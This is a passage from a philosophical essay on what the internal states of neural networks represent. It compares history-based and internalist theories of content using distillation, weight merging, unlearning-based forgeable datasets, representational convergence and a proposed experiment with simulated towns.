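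This is impressive because it means the pattern among a model's states can be distinctive enough to identify the corresponding states in another model. However, both sets of passages came from the same collection of Wikipedia-based questions and answers. The translator also connects one model's states only to another model's states, so it doesn't remove Newman's problem, that the same pattern may fit many different sets of things in the world.

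### A student that never saw the original text

Suppose engineers train a student from random weights using only text written by the Earth network, which learned "water" from people who wrote about H2O. A history-based theorist can say that the student's "water" still refers to H2O, because the chain from the liquid to the student passes through those writers and the Earth network.

Distilled networks are harder to account for if a theory of content emphasises selection. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the view that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, a function it gets from the system's evolution or learning. Training selected the student's states for matching the teacher. If the teacher outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the student succeeds by giving the same output. So its state might have the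 function of tracking what the teacher would output, rather than where the tower is. Landau and Keren stress that content also depends on how later parts of the system use a state, so the student's state may still represent the tower's location if the student uses it to plan journeys.

An internalist doesn't need to know who wrote the student's training text, because the Twin Earth network would have written the same text and so produced the same student. But the internalist can't infer from matching answers that the student and teacher share their narrow content, since their internal workings may differ. On Chalmers' account, they share it if they ought to reach the same conclusions about every scenario, which can be true despite many internal differences.

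### A model that no training run produced

Suppose engineers train one copy of a model on British texts, where "sycamore" usually names a maple, and another on American texts, where it usually names a plane tree, and then average the two copies' weights. The merged network was not itself trained on any text, but each of its weights depends equally on both copies. A history-based theorist could therefore say that "sycamore" is ambiguous in the merged network.

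That would be a strange verdict if the merged network consistently applied the word to maples and never to plane trees. Averaging gives the parents equal shares in each weight, but not necessarily equal influence on what the network does. The failed merge of the two small networks also got its weights from two working parents, but it gives the same answer to every input, so a network can't inherit content just by inheriting weights. A selection theorist could add that a merge gets functions of its own if developers try several mixtures and keep the one that performs best. But then an untested merge with the same weights would lack those functions.

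The internalist can look to the merged network's own answers about maples and plane trees. If these stay evenly split, its concept may be indeterminate too. The internalist must also accept that small changes in the mixing proportions could move the network from one concept to the other, perhaps without a sharp boundary.

### One set of weights, two histories

Research on data deletion comes closest to providing identical networks with different training histories. When somebody asks a company to remove their data from a model, the company may want to show that it could have trained the same model without that data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes how different datasets could produce the same weights. Each training step averages the changes that the examples in a small batch would make individually. If one example would raise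 a weight by 1 and another by 3, the step raises it by 2. A batch of two examples that would each raise the weight by 2 has the same effect on it. One could therefore replace a batch with another that has nearly the same effect.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls two datasets "forgeable" if either could feasibly yield the same weights up to a small error at each step. Matching the weights exactly is much harder. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reports earlier work in which tiny rounding errors grew during training and made exact replication infeasible.

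Suppose two networks ended up with the same weights by a fluke, though one was trained on articles about Kit Lee, the mayor of Ardley, and the other on text that never mentioned Lee. Asked who the mayor of Ardley is, both answer "Kit Lee". On a causal theory of reference, only the first network's answer refers to Lee through its training. The name in the second network's answer may refer to nobody, at least until a user supplies a causal connection.

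A moderate internalist can accept this difference in broad content and say that the two judgements also share a narrow content, roughly that the mayor of a town called Ardley is named Kit Lee. The history-based theorist can reply that they share only a pattern of activations. Still, we can predict what either network will output about Lee next without knowing its history. We need the history to explain why the first network was right, since the second was right by luck.

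Swampman, the accidental duplicate of a man, raises the same issue. Landau and Keren report Nicholas Shea's view that Swampman would have no settled contents at first, but would acquire them as he learned from success and failure. If a network's weights came from a random number generator and its developers kept them frozen after deployment, it could learn only within conversations. On Shea's view, unless that learning was enough, the network might answer questions correctly for years without its states representing anything.

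### The shared-cause objection

Even if separately trained networks develop the same internal states, it doesn't follow that those states have the same meaning whatever their history. That would follow only if a network's internal features determined what its states mean, and the similarity between networks doesn't show that they do.

The networks also have similar training histories. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that complete independence of training data is "unattainable" for today's large models, because most of them are trained on the same web pages, books and code. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varied the overlap in training data while keeping the architecture, task and amount of data the same, and found that more overlap generally led to more similar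 representations.

Architecture may also contribute to the similarity between models. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models scored 0.864 on CKA and trained ones 0.612. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* found almost no similarity between untrained models using a different measure, so it is unclear how much architecture contributes.

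Huh and colleagues themselves explain convergence by a common cause, since pictures and text both come from one world. They prove that, under idealised conditions, certain networks will represent two events as similar to the extent that

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

is high, where the probabilities concern how often a and b occur close together. If rain and umbrellas each turn up in 10% of observations and occur together in 5%, the value is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. Two networks that observe the same events will arrive at the same values whether they do so through pictures or words. But so would a network on Twin Earth, where XYZ falls from the clouds and people put up umbrellas just as often. The proof explains why the networks match without settling what their states are about.

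Internalists and history-based theorists should therefore both expect actual networks to match. If the probability of a match is the same on either theory, then

P(match | internalism) / P(match | history-based theory) = 1,

and observing the match gives us no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

### An experiment with invented towns

To separate the possible causes of convergence, we need networks whose histories differ in known ways. Researchers could write a program that simulates several towns and generates reports of journeys through them. Two collections of reports would describe the same town without sharing any sentences. A third would describe a different town with the same street plan but other street names, and a fourth would describe a town with a different plan. The researchers would train several networks on each collection, starting from different random weights, then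 compare shared neighbours, using shuffled pairs and untrained networks as controls.

| Networks trained on reports about | If shared sentences cause the match | If a shared town causes it | If a shared pattern causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same town, in different sentences | Low similarity | High | High |
| Two towns with the same plan | Low | Low | High |
| Two towns with different plans | Low | Low | Low |

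The second row matters most. The proof by Huh and colleagues suggests that similarity should be high there, because the networks receive only reports and the reports have the same pattern. A translator like the one Jha and colleagues built might then identify the corresponding streets without being given any matched pairs. The networks would be alike inside, at least as far as the towns are concerned, but trained on reports about different places, so a shared subject could no longer explain the match.

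The researchers could next give one network a list matching the other town's street names to the names it knows, and ask it for directions in that other town. If its directions were immediately good, its internal map and the list would explain its success, regardless of which town it had learned about. This would be a reason to say that the two networks share some content, such as that a town has a certain layout. A history-based theorist could still hold that, before the network received the list, its street names referred only to streets in the town it had learned about.

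We should also look for networks that have the same history but differ internally. The small models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied may be examples. Suppose two of them were trained on the same sentences about elms, but one treats elms as trees and the other treats them as a kind of fish. A theory that assigns content by history alone gives "elm" the same content in both networks, so it can't use content to explain why their answers differ. An internalist can say that the networks have different concepts, although a history-based theorist may reply that one of them is wrong about elms.
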